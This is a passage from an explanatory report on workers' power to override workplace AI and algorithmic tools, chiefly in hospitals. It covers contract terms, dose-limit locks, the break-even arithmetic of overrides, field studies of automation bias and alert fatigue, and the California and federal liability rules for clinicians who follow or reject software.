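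| Paper or manual fallback | A union, or an inspector if a regulation requires it | Extra work, and records that may disagree |
| Protection for a request to override | A union, labor agency or court | Handling complaints |
| Named person with a deadline | A union, using phone or message records | Someone on call for every shift |
| Order to change or suspend the software | An arbitrator, regulator or court that has the power | Losing the tool's benefits while it is off |

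Laws that require vendors to build in an override, such as the EU's AI Act, have the widest reach, because every customer gets the override whether or not its workers have a union. But a vendor can comply by supplying a button that a hospital then reserves for managers, so workers also need rules about who may use it.

Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, told senators on behalf of the union National Nurses United that clinicians must have a legal right to override AI, but that this right was "not sufficient." She wanted developers and hospitals to prove that a tool was safe and effective for the particular patients concerned before using it on them. That would stop some bad tools early, when stopping them is easiest. It would also delay good ones, which would harm patients whom a working alert could have saved.

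Castillo also proposed that hospitals be required to bargain with unions over AI in order to take part in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. Few hospitals could survive without Medicare's money, so they would take the rule seriously, but officials would also hesitate to expel a hospital for breaking it.

A hospital does not have to wait for a regulator before asking its vendor for a control. It could put these terms in the purchase contract:

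> 1. The Vendor shall provide a function that lets the nurse caring for a patient change or reject any score the software produces for that patient.
> 2. The Vendor shall not remove or restrict this function without the Hospital's written consent.
> 3. The Vendor shall not prevent the Hospital or its staff from discussing faults in the software.

The second term covers updates. The third addresses Castillo's complaint that health care AI companies impose gag clauses on users, which could stop a nurse who finds a dangerous fault from warning nurses elsewhere. A large hospital chain can probably get such terms, but a small hospital might have to negotiate alongside others. The weakness of purchasing terms is that workers are not parties to the contract, so if the vendor removes the control and the hospital doesn't mind, a nurse cannot sue the vendor. Her union would need a promise from the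 hospital to keep the control working.

Some nurses can already question a new device before their hospital introduces it. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used her contract to request a formal discussion before UC Davis introduced the BioButton. The nurses asked how it would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers and saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. UC Davis introduced the device anyway, then dropped it after about a year, saying that the alerts offered no clear advantage over the hospital's existing monitoring. The nurses got a meeting under their contract, but a rule requiring the hospital to answer their questions before the launch would have helped them more.

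The way software is configured can also reduce the need for an override. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston uses a tool that estimates a patient's risk from how often nurses check on him and what they write. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a warning prompts the nurse to work out what is going on. If a warning is only a prompt to check on the patient, she can do so, decide that he is fine, and move on without anyone's permission.

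### Getting an answer in time

A manual fallback lets people do the work without the software. At University of Michigan Health-Sparrow in Lansing, the record system generates the report that one nurse hands to the next. Jeff Breslin, a nurse there, told Hwang that a report once left out information about a medication. He said he could have given the patient a harmful dose if he had not found the information elsewhere in the chart. The nurses want to go back to reporting to each other in person or by phone.

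In the union's 2024 survey, about 12 percent of nurses said software generated their handoff reports, and 48 percent of nurses whose employers used such reports said the reports did not match their own assessments. A nurse who finds a report inaccurate can phone the nurse taking over, which takes both of them a few minutes and lets the second nurse ask questions. Paper works less well for medication records, because a nurse who looks only at the screen may not see that a colleague has already given a dose. Hospitals have written procedures for working on paper when their computers fail, and they could extend these to a single faulty tool, as long as someone promptly enters the changes in the main record.

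Protecting a worker's request to override is easy. It would let a nurse like Beebe call a physician to question an alert without worrying that the call could get her into trouble. The Right to Override Act would protect attempts to override, while California lawmakers removed similar protection from AB 2575. This protection alone would not help if a supervisor never calls back.

That is why a deadline is so useful. A collective agreement could say:

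> If a nurse asks to override a score or instruction and has no control for doing so, the house supervisor shall answer within 15 minutes and give a reason for any refusal. If the supervisor does not answer in time, the nurse's assessment applies until the supervisor does.

The second sentence matters most, because without it a supervisor can refuse by ignoring the phone. A delivery company might choose five minutes for a driver stopped at a closed road, and a hotel might allow longer for a room list. Bills that require "timely" overrides leave the length of the wait open to dispute. An arbitrator can check a 15-minute limit against the phone records without deciding who was right about the patient, so the rule largely avoids Governor Newsom's objection that labor officials lack clinical expertise.

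The supervisor can still refuse. In the ward with 20 patients, the clause would get the charge nurse a prompt answer about the sixth nurse, but even if the answer were yes, she would still need the staffing rule to get that nurse onto the ward. But 20 refusals in a month, each with a written reason, would give the union good evidence that the software or the budget is wrong.

When the same fault keeps returning, somebody should be able to order the employer to fix it. In an American hospital, the collective agreement would usually have to give an arbitrator that power. Narrow orders are usually best, because switching off a whole alert means nurses lose its correct warnings too. For example, an arbitrator could order a hospital to stop its sepsis protocol from starting fluids automatically for dialysis patients, but leave the alert running for everyone else. Acuity software is easier to suspend,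 because the hospital can keep the scores on the screen and staff the ward from the nurses' own assessments until the fault is fixed.

### Controls that should stay locked

Some controls should be hard to override, such as limits on medication. Many hospitals use infusion pumps programmed with limits for each drug. A nurse can dismiss the warning from a "soft" limit, but a "hard" limit stops her from starting the infusion until she changes the dose.

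Suppose a nurse means to enter 5.0 on a pump but accidentally types 50, ten times the usual dose. She would be grateful if the pump blocked it. If she could dismiss every warning with one tap, she might dismiss this one too, particularly after a night of false alarms. Hard limits mostly catch slips like this, rather than the deliberate decisions that a right to override exists to protect.

Even a good dose limit will sometimes be wrong. A patient who has taken strong painkillers for years may need a dose that would kill someone else, so the hospital should let a pharmacist or physician approve a higher dose quickly, at any hour. If approval takes too long or the limits are too tight, nurses may run the pump without its drug limits, which is more dangerous than using limits they can override.

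A lock is easiest to justify when the mistake would be severe and hard to reverse, the software has the facts it needs, and waiting for a second person is safe. A tenfold overdose of a strong painkiller usually meets all three conditions. The fluid order for Adam Hart's dialysis patient did not, because the protocol called for a treatment without accounting for her kidneys. Beebe's case falls in between. The risk of a blood test is small compared with that of untreated sepsis, so a hospital can reasonably ask a nurse to speak to a physician before skipping the test, as long as the physician answers.

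An acuity score does not need this kind of lock. A hospital may want to keep the software's original score to check whether nurses routinely ask for too many staff, but it can store the nurse's figure beside it and use hers to staff the next shift.

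## Do workers use the power to override, and do results improve?

Workers vary widely in how often they override software. Clerks in Polish job centers changed a program's result in fewer than 1 percent of cases, while child welfare workers in Pennsylvania declined about a third of their tool's strongest recommendations. In studies of hiring managers and retail merchants, results got worse on average when people overrode the software, but people did better when they knew something the software didn't.

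### When overriding reduces errors

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 percent are wrong. Workers who always follow it make 100 errors. If they can override it, they might catch 60 percent of the wrong recommendations, which leaves 40 errors. But they might also override 5 percent of the 900 right ones, which adds 45 errors, for a total of 85.

If only 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the same workers increase the number of errors. They catch 30 of the 50 errors but wrongly override an average of 47.5 correct recommendations, so total errors rise from 50 to 67.5. They are as skilled as before, but they have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject.

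| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors if workers always follow | Errors they miss | Errors they add | Errors if workers can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 49.5 | 53.5 |

A short formula gives the point at which overriding starts to help. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that workers catch, and f the share of right ones that they override. For each recommendation, overriding removes an average of p × d errors and adds (1 − p) × f. It helps when the first number is larger, which is when

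p > f / (d + f)

If workers catch 60 percent of the AI's errors (d) and wrongly override 5 percent of its correct recommendations (f), the break-even error rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7 percent. Workers can lower this rate much more by overriding fewer correct recommendations than by catching more errors. Catching 90 percent of errors would lower it only to 5.3 percent, while wrongly overriding just 1 percent of correct recommendations would lower it to 1.6 percent.

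The formula assumes that a worker who rejects a wrong recommendation then does the right thing, and that all errors are equally costly. The second assumption is rarely true. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe unsupervised pricing programs that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny. The penny prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A person who caught only mistakes like these could save a company money even if she often overrode good prices.

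If following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even rate falls from 7.7 percent to 0.8 percent. If rejecting a right one does ten times as much harm, the rate rises to 45 percent. With sepsis alerts, either mistake can be the worse one. A nurse who follows a false alert may only draw some unnecessary blood, while a patient may die if a nurse dismisses a true one. But for Adam Hart's dialysis patient in Nevada, following the protocol could have been the more harmful mistake.

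### What happened when people overrode

Most of the field studies predate today's AI and examine much simpler software. They are still useful because they recorded what people did in real jobs, where their decisions had consequences.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

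The 445 managers varied widely in how often they made exceptions, and those who made more hired people who quit or lost their jobs sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate (a typical difference between managers) was associated with hires staying 6 to 7 percent less time in the job. Shorter stays were a serious problem for these companies because half of all workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

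The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after the green ones had said no. To check, they compared red applicants hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants hired from the same pool in a later month. The green applicants stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the red ones, and the yellow applicants about 12 percent longer. In the companies that measured output, the managers' exceptions didn't noticeably raise it either.

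The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A housekeeper who chooses a bad route between rooms, by contrast, finds out the same day. The researchers also caution that managers' judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants at a car parts retailer significantly reduced profitability overall when they overrode the software's decisions, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The merchants may have done better on these products because a new product has little sales history for a program to learn from. Based on this result, the retailer could have let merchants override the tool for new products and discouraged them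 from doing so for old ones.

Warehouse packers at the Chinese company Alibaba receive instructions from a program on which box to use and what order to pack the items in. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and that this slowed packing. Sometimes packers had information that led them to a better solution than the program's. At other times they were unable or unwilling to carry out a complicated arrangement exactly.

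The researchers then revised the program to predict when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box and adjust its instructions in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. For the packages that the new version singled out, packers switched to a larger box 23.8 percent of the time, down from 29.5 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. Disciplining packers for departing from the instructions might have hidden the pattern that led to this improvement.

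The best evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rated the risk of each case from 1 to 20. It labeled some of the riskiest cases "mandatory," and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated.

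A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families, partly because it read entries in their records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The results of the investigations mostly supported the workers' judgment. The county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and to 15 percent of the rest.

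Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases labeled mandatory and 57 percent of those the tool had labeled mandatory by mistake. Even so, they were willing to ask a supervisor for permission to disagree.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still see the families' original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They do not know whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The same doubt applies to a nurse who has never rated a patient's condition without software.

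Poland's job centers had less success. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change a person's group but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Panoptykon attributed the low rate to clerks lacking time, fearing their supervisors' reaction, and assuming that the computer was objective. The rate could also mean that the program was nearly always right. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against it.

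Amazon warehouse managers have recently been bypassing software that rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move to busier spots, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Company documents projected that the software would save nearly 7 million hours of labor and $193 million a year. Some managers think warehouses change too fast for an algorithm to account for every situation, while Amazon thinks their interventions keep the software from working properly.

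Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this, such as a trial in which only some shifts follow the software. The projection comes to about $28 per hour saved, so it seems to count mostly wages. If so, it would not measure the effect on workers who have to change tasks several times an hour.

### Do doctors notice when AI is wrong?

Most recent studies of clinicians compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. These studies show whether the AI's advice helps, but usually not whether a doctor who can reject it does better than the AI alone.

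*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it.

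The assistant also produced suggestions when doctors could not see them, which let the researchers test how much a wrong suggestion misled people. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time. Doctors who had not seen it did so 39 percent of the time, because the cases were hard. The 17-percentage-point difference could be due to chance. One of the three authors works for the assistant's maker, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have far surpassed.

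Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
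|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only on correct suggestions might conclude that experience no longer mattered. These figures come from a simulation, so they do not measure how often radiologists miss a real product's errors.

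Doctors may also fail to learn from results that contradict an AI system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictional patients with an imaginary disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians saw the result after each decision.

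The 105 physicians included in the analysis gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56 percent of the others. On average, each physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients in the second group, so six or seven fewer patients would have recovered. The physicians also rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians didn't realize it.

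These physicians could not examine their patients, so they could discover the error only by comparing dozens of outcomes, whereas Hart could see a catheter. People are probably much better at noticing that a recommendation doesn't fit the person in front of them than at noticing that a system is slightly wrong about everyone. Someone has to analyze the records to find the second kind of error, and a right to override does little to correct it.

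Two other studies suggest that doctors do not especially defer to AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or from a human specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial with real patients that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. It found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and concluded that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output. That is reassuring, though the notes would look the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot when it was right.

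### Why people override too little or too much

Automation bias, or trusting a system too much, leads to two kinds of error. A nurse makes an error of commission if she gives fluids to a dialysis patient because an alert calls for them. She makes an error of omission if no alert appears and she therefore fails to check on a patient who is getting worse. A right to override can help only with the first kind, because the second involves no recommendation to reject.

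In their summary of earlier research, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people are more prone to automation bias when a task is complex or time is short. This bias also gets worse when the output is hard to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review on medical education, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. The review adds that explaining a recommendation doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong one.

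Fear of blame can also discourage workers from overriding AI. Doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

Alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after too many false or unimportant ones, has the opposite effect. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and an alert correctly flags 16 of them. It also flags 10 percent of the 980 patients without sepsis, another 98. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, about one in seven, are correct. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about six times out of seven but would miss 16 patients with a life-threatening condition.

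A manager can therefore learn almost nothing about a worker from an override rate alone. In this example, a nurse who examined every flagged patient and made no mistakes would override 86 percent of the alerts. If her manager set a target of, say, 20 percent, she would have to treat dozens of patients for sepsis they didn't have.

*Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2026), a review of randomized trials, found that clinicians followed software's advice between 17 and 74 percent of the time in the studies that measured it. Reasons for not using the tools included alert fatigue and a lack of training and time. Reducing false alarms was one of the few changes that helped.

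Workload can make people either follow software too much or ignore it. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, Yesil (2026) reports on a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system that gives doctors advice from several large language models, in a busy emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but the share of doctors using the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28 percent, so a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a one in five chance four hours later.

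Tired people usually do whatever takes the least effort. They skip advice if they have to open a separate program to get it, and if an order starts automatically unless they cancel it, they are likely to let it run. A hospital should therefore not assume that staff who ignore a tool late in a shift have judged it wrong, or that staff who follow one have agreed with it.

Hospitals can avoid alert fatigue by using tools that doctors consult only when they want to. Clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, clicked a button to ask an early version of the chain's AI assistant for feedback and made all the decisions themselves (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). But the SHAKED trial suggests that busy clinicians may not consult such tools.

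Tools built into the normal course of work seem to get better results than passive alerts. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, found a clear difference between the two. In one American study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38 percent lower when clinicians had a built-in tool. An employer that wants those benefits has good reason to discourage staff from bypassing the tool, but it can do so without requiring them to accept every recommendation.

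### A small power to change the answer

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms them. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found a simple way to reduce it in experiments published in 2018. They asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them a statistical model that was imperfect but better than most participants.

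People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and permission to move a forecast by a few points worked about as well as permission to move it further. People who could make adjustments relied on the model more, so they also made better forecasts than people who had to use it unchanged or not at all.

This gives employers a practical reason to allow limited overrides. A delivery company could let drivers swap nearby stops but not rearrange the whole route. If that made drivers more willing to follow the rest of the route, the company could benefit overall even if some swaps were mistakes. But the evidence comes from forecasting tasks in which nobody got hurt. A nurse who thinks a dose is dangerous must be able to withhold it, and being allowed to reduce it by 2 percent would not be enough.

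The experiments also show how an employer could misuse workers' small power to override, since workers might accept a bad system more readily when they can change something trivial about it.

### Can a right to override excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued in 2022 that most of these policies expect oversight that people are generally unable to provide, and that they also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and so avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all.

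Green proposed that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. If the agency relies on human oversight to make the system safe, it should present evidence that the oversight works, and the public should be able to review its case. A hospital following this proposal would test whether nurses catch a sepsis alert's errors before it tells regulators that they do.

The experiments with radiologists and physicians support Green's first point and suggest that employers should not count on staff to catch most of a system's errors. The Allegheny County study is the best evidence against it, because call workers there corrected many of the tool's mistakes. They had independent information and experience, which Poland's clerks may have lacked. Green's claim is therefore sound as a warning against assuming that people can oversee algorithms, but too strong if it means that they can't.

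His second point is harder to answer, because employers such as Hart's hospital already defend their systems this way. But Green was writing about rules that allow a system because humans oversee it, and a right to override does not have to be used that way. A law can give nurses the right to reject an alert and also require the hospital to prove that the alert is safe, as National Nurses United has asked Congress to do.

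Taking the right away would also not improve the system. Until someone fixes or removes a bad alert, the nurse on duty is the last person who can stop it from harming a patient. The danger Green describes is greatest when an employer gets credit for the nurse's vigilance without giving her the time and information she needs. One remedy is to require employers to publish how often a system is wrong and how many of its errors staff catch.

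### What better AI changes

As AI improves, overriding will reduce errors only if workers become more selective. Suppose only 1 percent of recommendations are wrong. Workers who still caught 60 percent of the errors could reject no more than about 6 in every 1,000 correct recommendations before they caused more errors than they prevented.

Workers may also get worse at catching errors, because it is hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. If they caught only 20 percent and still overrode 5 percent of the correct recommendations, the break-even error rate would rise from 7.7 to 20 percent.

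In some diagnostic tasks, doctors already do worse by disagreeing with AI. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, notes that language models often match physicians at diagnosis and sometimes exceed them. In a 2024 trial that used written cases, doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent, barely more than the 74 percent scored by doctors without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors would therefore have outscored both groups by copying the model's answers.

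That review objects that such tests give the model a neat summary of the symptoms. A physician in an emergency department can see a patient grimace, hear labored breathing and feel a rigid abdomen, and somebody has to notice those signs before they can appear in a summary. This is a good objection for bedside care, but a weaker one for tasks where the software and the worker have the same information, such as reading a scan.

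AI systems also tend to perform worse on the job than in tests on old data. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that performance dropped when hospitals used tools on new patients at several sites, though some of those tools still reduced deaths among high-risk patients. An employer that relies on the vendor's error rate may therefore conclude too early that overrides do more harm than good.

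More capable models will make fewer reasoning errors, so the mistakes that remain will probably come from missing information. A model can't account for a fact that nobody has given it. Its data may not show that an elevator broke ten minutes ago, or that a patient has stopped taking her pills. Workers are good at catching these mistakes because they only need one fact that the system lacks, rather than better reasoning.

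Workers' local knowledge will therefore remain useful longer than their general expertise, but that advantage won't last forever. A hotel can connect its elevators to the housekeeping app, and a hospital can put cameras in its rooms. Each new source of information gives workers fewer reasons to override the AI, though it may also subject them to more surveillance.

Software could also prompt workers for information it lacks. If a routing program let a driver report a closed road and then recalculated the route, he would rarely need to override it. When software has all the relevant facts and is seldom wrong, employers will have a strong argument for expecting workers to follow it unless they can give a specific reason not to.

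### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

An accurate recommendation can still harm the worker who follows it. A housekeeping app may correctly identify the room a guest needs next and send a housekeeper to another floor with a heavy cart to clean it. The hotel would count no error, and the vendor may be right that the app raises productivity, but neither fact shows how the work affects her back.

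The break-even formula cannot settle a case like this, because the housekeeper and the hotel disagree about what counts as an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly point out that a child welfare worker may trust a risk score and still have good reasons not to follow it, because risk is only one thing she has to consider.

Constant measurement by software can also wear people down. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a Eurofound study that links algorithmic performance monitoring to greater strain, exhaustion, and conflict between work and family. The study does not prove that monitoring causes these problems, since employers may monitor the most stressful jobs most closely. A right to override would not end the monitoring, but it could give a worker some relief, for example by letting her do a lighter task between two heavy ones.

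Professional duty is another reason. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 survey of doctors who advise ambulance crews remotely, respondents insisted on making every final decision. One wrote that the doctor must remember it is "their responsibility to make and be accountable for the decision." A nurse or doctor can hardly accept that responsibility if her employer can order her to do something she believes will hurt the patient.

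Duty also limits how a professional may use the right to override. If a system is better than she is at a particular diagnosis, her duty to the patient is a reason to give weight to its recommendation. If she has examined the patient and believes an instruction is harmful, she should be able to refuse it, but she can't appeal to duty if she ignored the system because she was in a hurry or disliked being told what to do.

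Workers could avoid some overrides if they had a say in the software's design. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an OECD experiment in three German firms based on this idea. In a laboratory, workers used a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should operate.

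The participants agreed on a design that they thought would improve the jobs without losing the productivity gains. Nobody had to override an instruction. The result is based on participants' opinions of a simulation, so it does not show that the design would maintain output on a factory floor. Milanez calls for further studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

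## Who is responsible when a worker could have overridden the system?

A right to override software can turn into a duty to override it. If a nurse is allowed to reject a patient's risk score and the patient is injured, the hospital or the software's vendor can argue that the injury is her fault because she should have rejected the score. A delivery driver can face the same problem if his app sends him under a bridge that is too low for his truck. His employer may rate him on how closely he follows the app's route and still blame him for following it under the bridge.

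The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026) described a fatal case in its analysis of AB 2575, a bill on clinical software that Governor Newsom later vetoed. A nurse on a telephone advice line followed a protocol that an algorithm had suggested and concluded that a patient's condition was benign. But the patient had pneumonia, respiratory failure and kidney failure, and died several days later. Liz Ortega, the bill's author, said that health care workers risk professional and legal blame "when they follow algorithmic recommendations that fail."

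### A patient sues the nurse, the hospital and the vendor

A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between someone's wrongdoing and an injury, so that the law no longer holds that person liable. For example, if a builder leaves a hole uncovered and a stranger deliberately pushes someone into it, a court may decide that only the stranger is liable.

Suppose a hospital's software scores patients from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to get worse. Because of a design fault, it gives a man with internal bleeding a 2. His nurse follows the score and checks on him every four hours instead of every hour. By the time she finds him unconscious, he has permanent brain damage, and he sues for $1 million.

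The patient claims that a careful nurse would have noticed how pale he was and overridden the score. He also claims that the hospital is liable both for its nurse's mistake and for using software it had not tested, and that the vendor sold a faulty product.

The jury could divide the fault among the vendor, the hospital, and the nurse. To avoid a share of it, the vendor would argue that the score was only advice, that the nurse was free to override it, and that her failure to do so was a superseding cause. The hospital could make the same argument to defend its decision to use the software.

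| Whose fault | If the jury divides the fault | If the nurse's failure is a superseding cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital, for using untested software | $450,000 | $0 |
| Vendor | $350,000 | $0 |

The hospital would normally pay the nurse's share too, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. It would pay $650,000 in the first case and the full $1 million in the second, so it has little to gain from blaming the nurse. It has more to gain from blaming a physician it does not employ, because it might then pay nothing. The vendor benefits from shifting blame to the clinician, regardless of who employs them.

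Even if the hospital pays, the nurse's career can suffer. A malpractice payment made on her behalf goes into a federal database that hospitals check, and her licensing board may investigate her.

Courts already have a good reason to reject the vendor's argument. They usually treat a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was hard to foresee, and the vendor sells its scores for nurses to rely on. But even a weak defense can prolong a lawsuit and push an injured patient to settle for less.

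### What AB 2575 would have changed

Under the final text of AB 2575, published by CalMatters, defendants who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system could not have used the defense that a worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. In the example, this would have ruled out the table's last column.

The vendor could still have argued that the nurse deserved most of the blame, because the bill allowed evidence of other people's fault. It also allowed evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a vendor might have made much the same argument in those terms. The ban would not have applied in malpractice suits against licensed clinicians, so a physician who had chosen a tool for her own practice could still have used the defense.

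A late addition let defendants show that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as giving the health facility clear disclaimers about the software's limits. This could have been unfair to nurses, because a vendor could have defended itself with a warning it had sent to the hospital even if nobody had shown it to the nurse. Lawmakers had by then removed her right to ask for such information.

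The hospitals complained that they could no longer correct a clinician's mistakes. *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), a July briefing from the California Hospital Association, also includes this complaint. The complaint was about the ban on retaliation, since the superseding-cause provision did not restrict discipline.

Newsom's veto message did not discuss this provision, so his view of it is unknown, as Nonalgorithmic points out. A future bill could include the provision without the retaliation rules he objected to.

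Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot raise the related defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In its analysis, the California Assembly (2025) called the law "largely preemptive" because no court had yet tested that defense. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the law covers the whole supply chain, from the developer of the underlying model to the business that uses the finished product.

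AB 316 therefore stops the hospital and the vendor from blaming the software, but they can still blame the nurse. AB 2575 would have limited their ability to do so. AB 316 also lets a company dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, so TechNet, a technology industry group, seems to have exaggerated when it warned that the law risked making companies liable for any harm associated with AI.

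A missing override control can also affect liability. In an example from the Assembly's analysis, a navigation program makes a self-driving car speed up at a road closure and hit a pedestrian. The software company could argue that the carmaker shares the fault because it did not install a manual override. By the same reasoning, a hospital that prevents its nurses from changing a score should find it harder to blame them for leaving it unchanged.

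### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, S. 2081, in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits when a professional, such as a physician or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and document its known limits and failures. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

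The bill is based on the idea that a professional who knows a tool's limits can decide when to trust it. That is reasonable for a surgeon who chooses her own software and has time to read the documentation, but much less so for a nurse whose hospital chose the software and expects her to act on its score within minutes. If the nurse counts as a professional under the bill, the vendor in the example could avoid paying anything, and the patient would have to recover damages from her and the hospital. The California Nurses Association cites the bill as evidence that developers want to be shielded from liability.

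Developers may already have some protection from liability. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor about a risk does not also have to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026) that the doctrine may also protect the developer of a tool that advises clinicians, but only from claims that it failed to warn patients. The developer loses this protection if a chatbot advises patients directly. A vendor can therefore reduce its legal risk by putting a clinician between its software and the patient, even if the clinician has no practical way to check the output.

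### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people blame a human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

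The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car shows how hard it can be to decide who is responsible when a worker could have overridden the system. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors said that Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had not designed its software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

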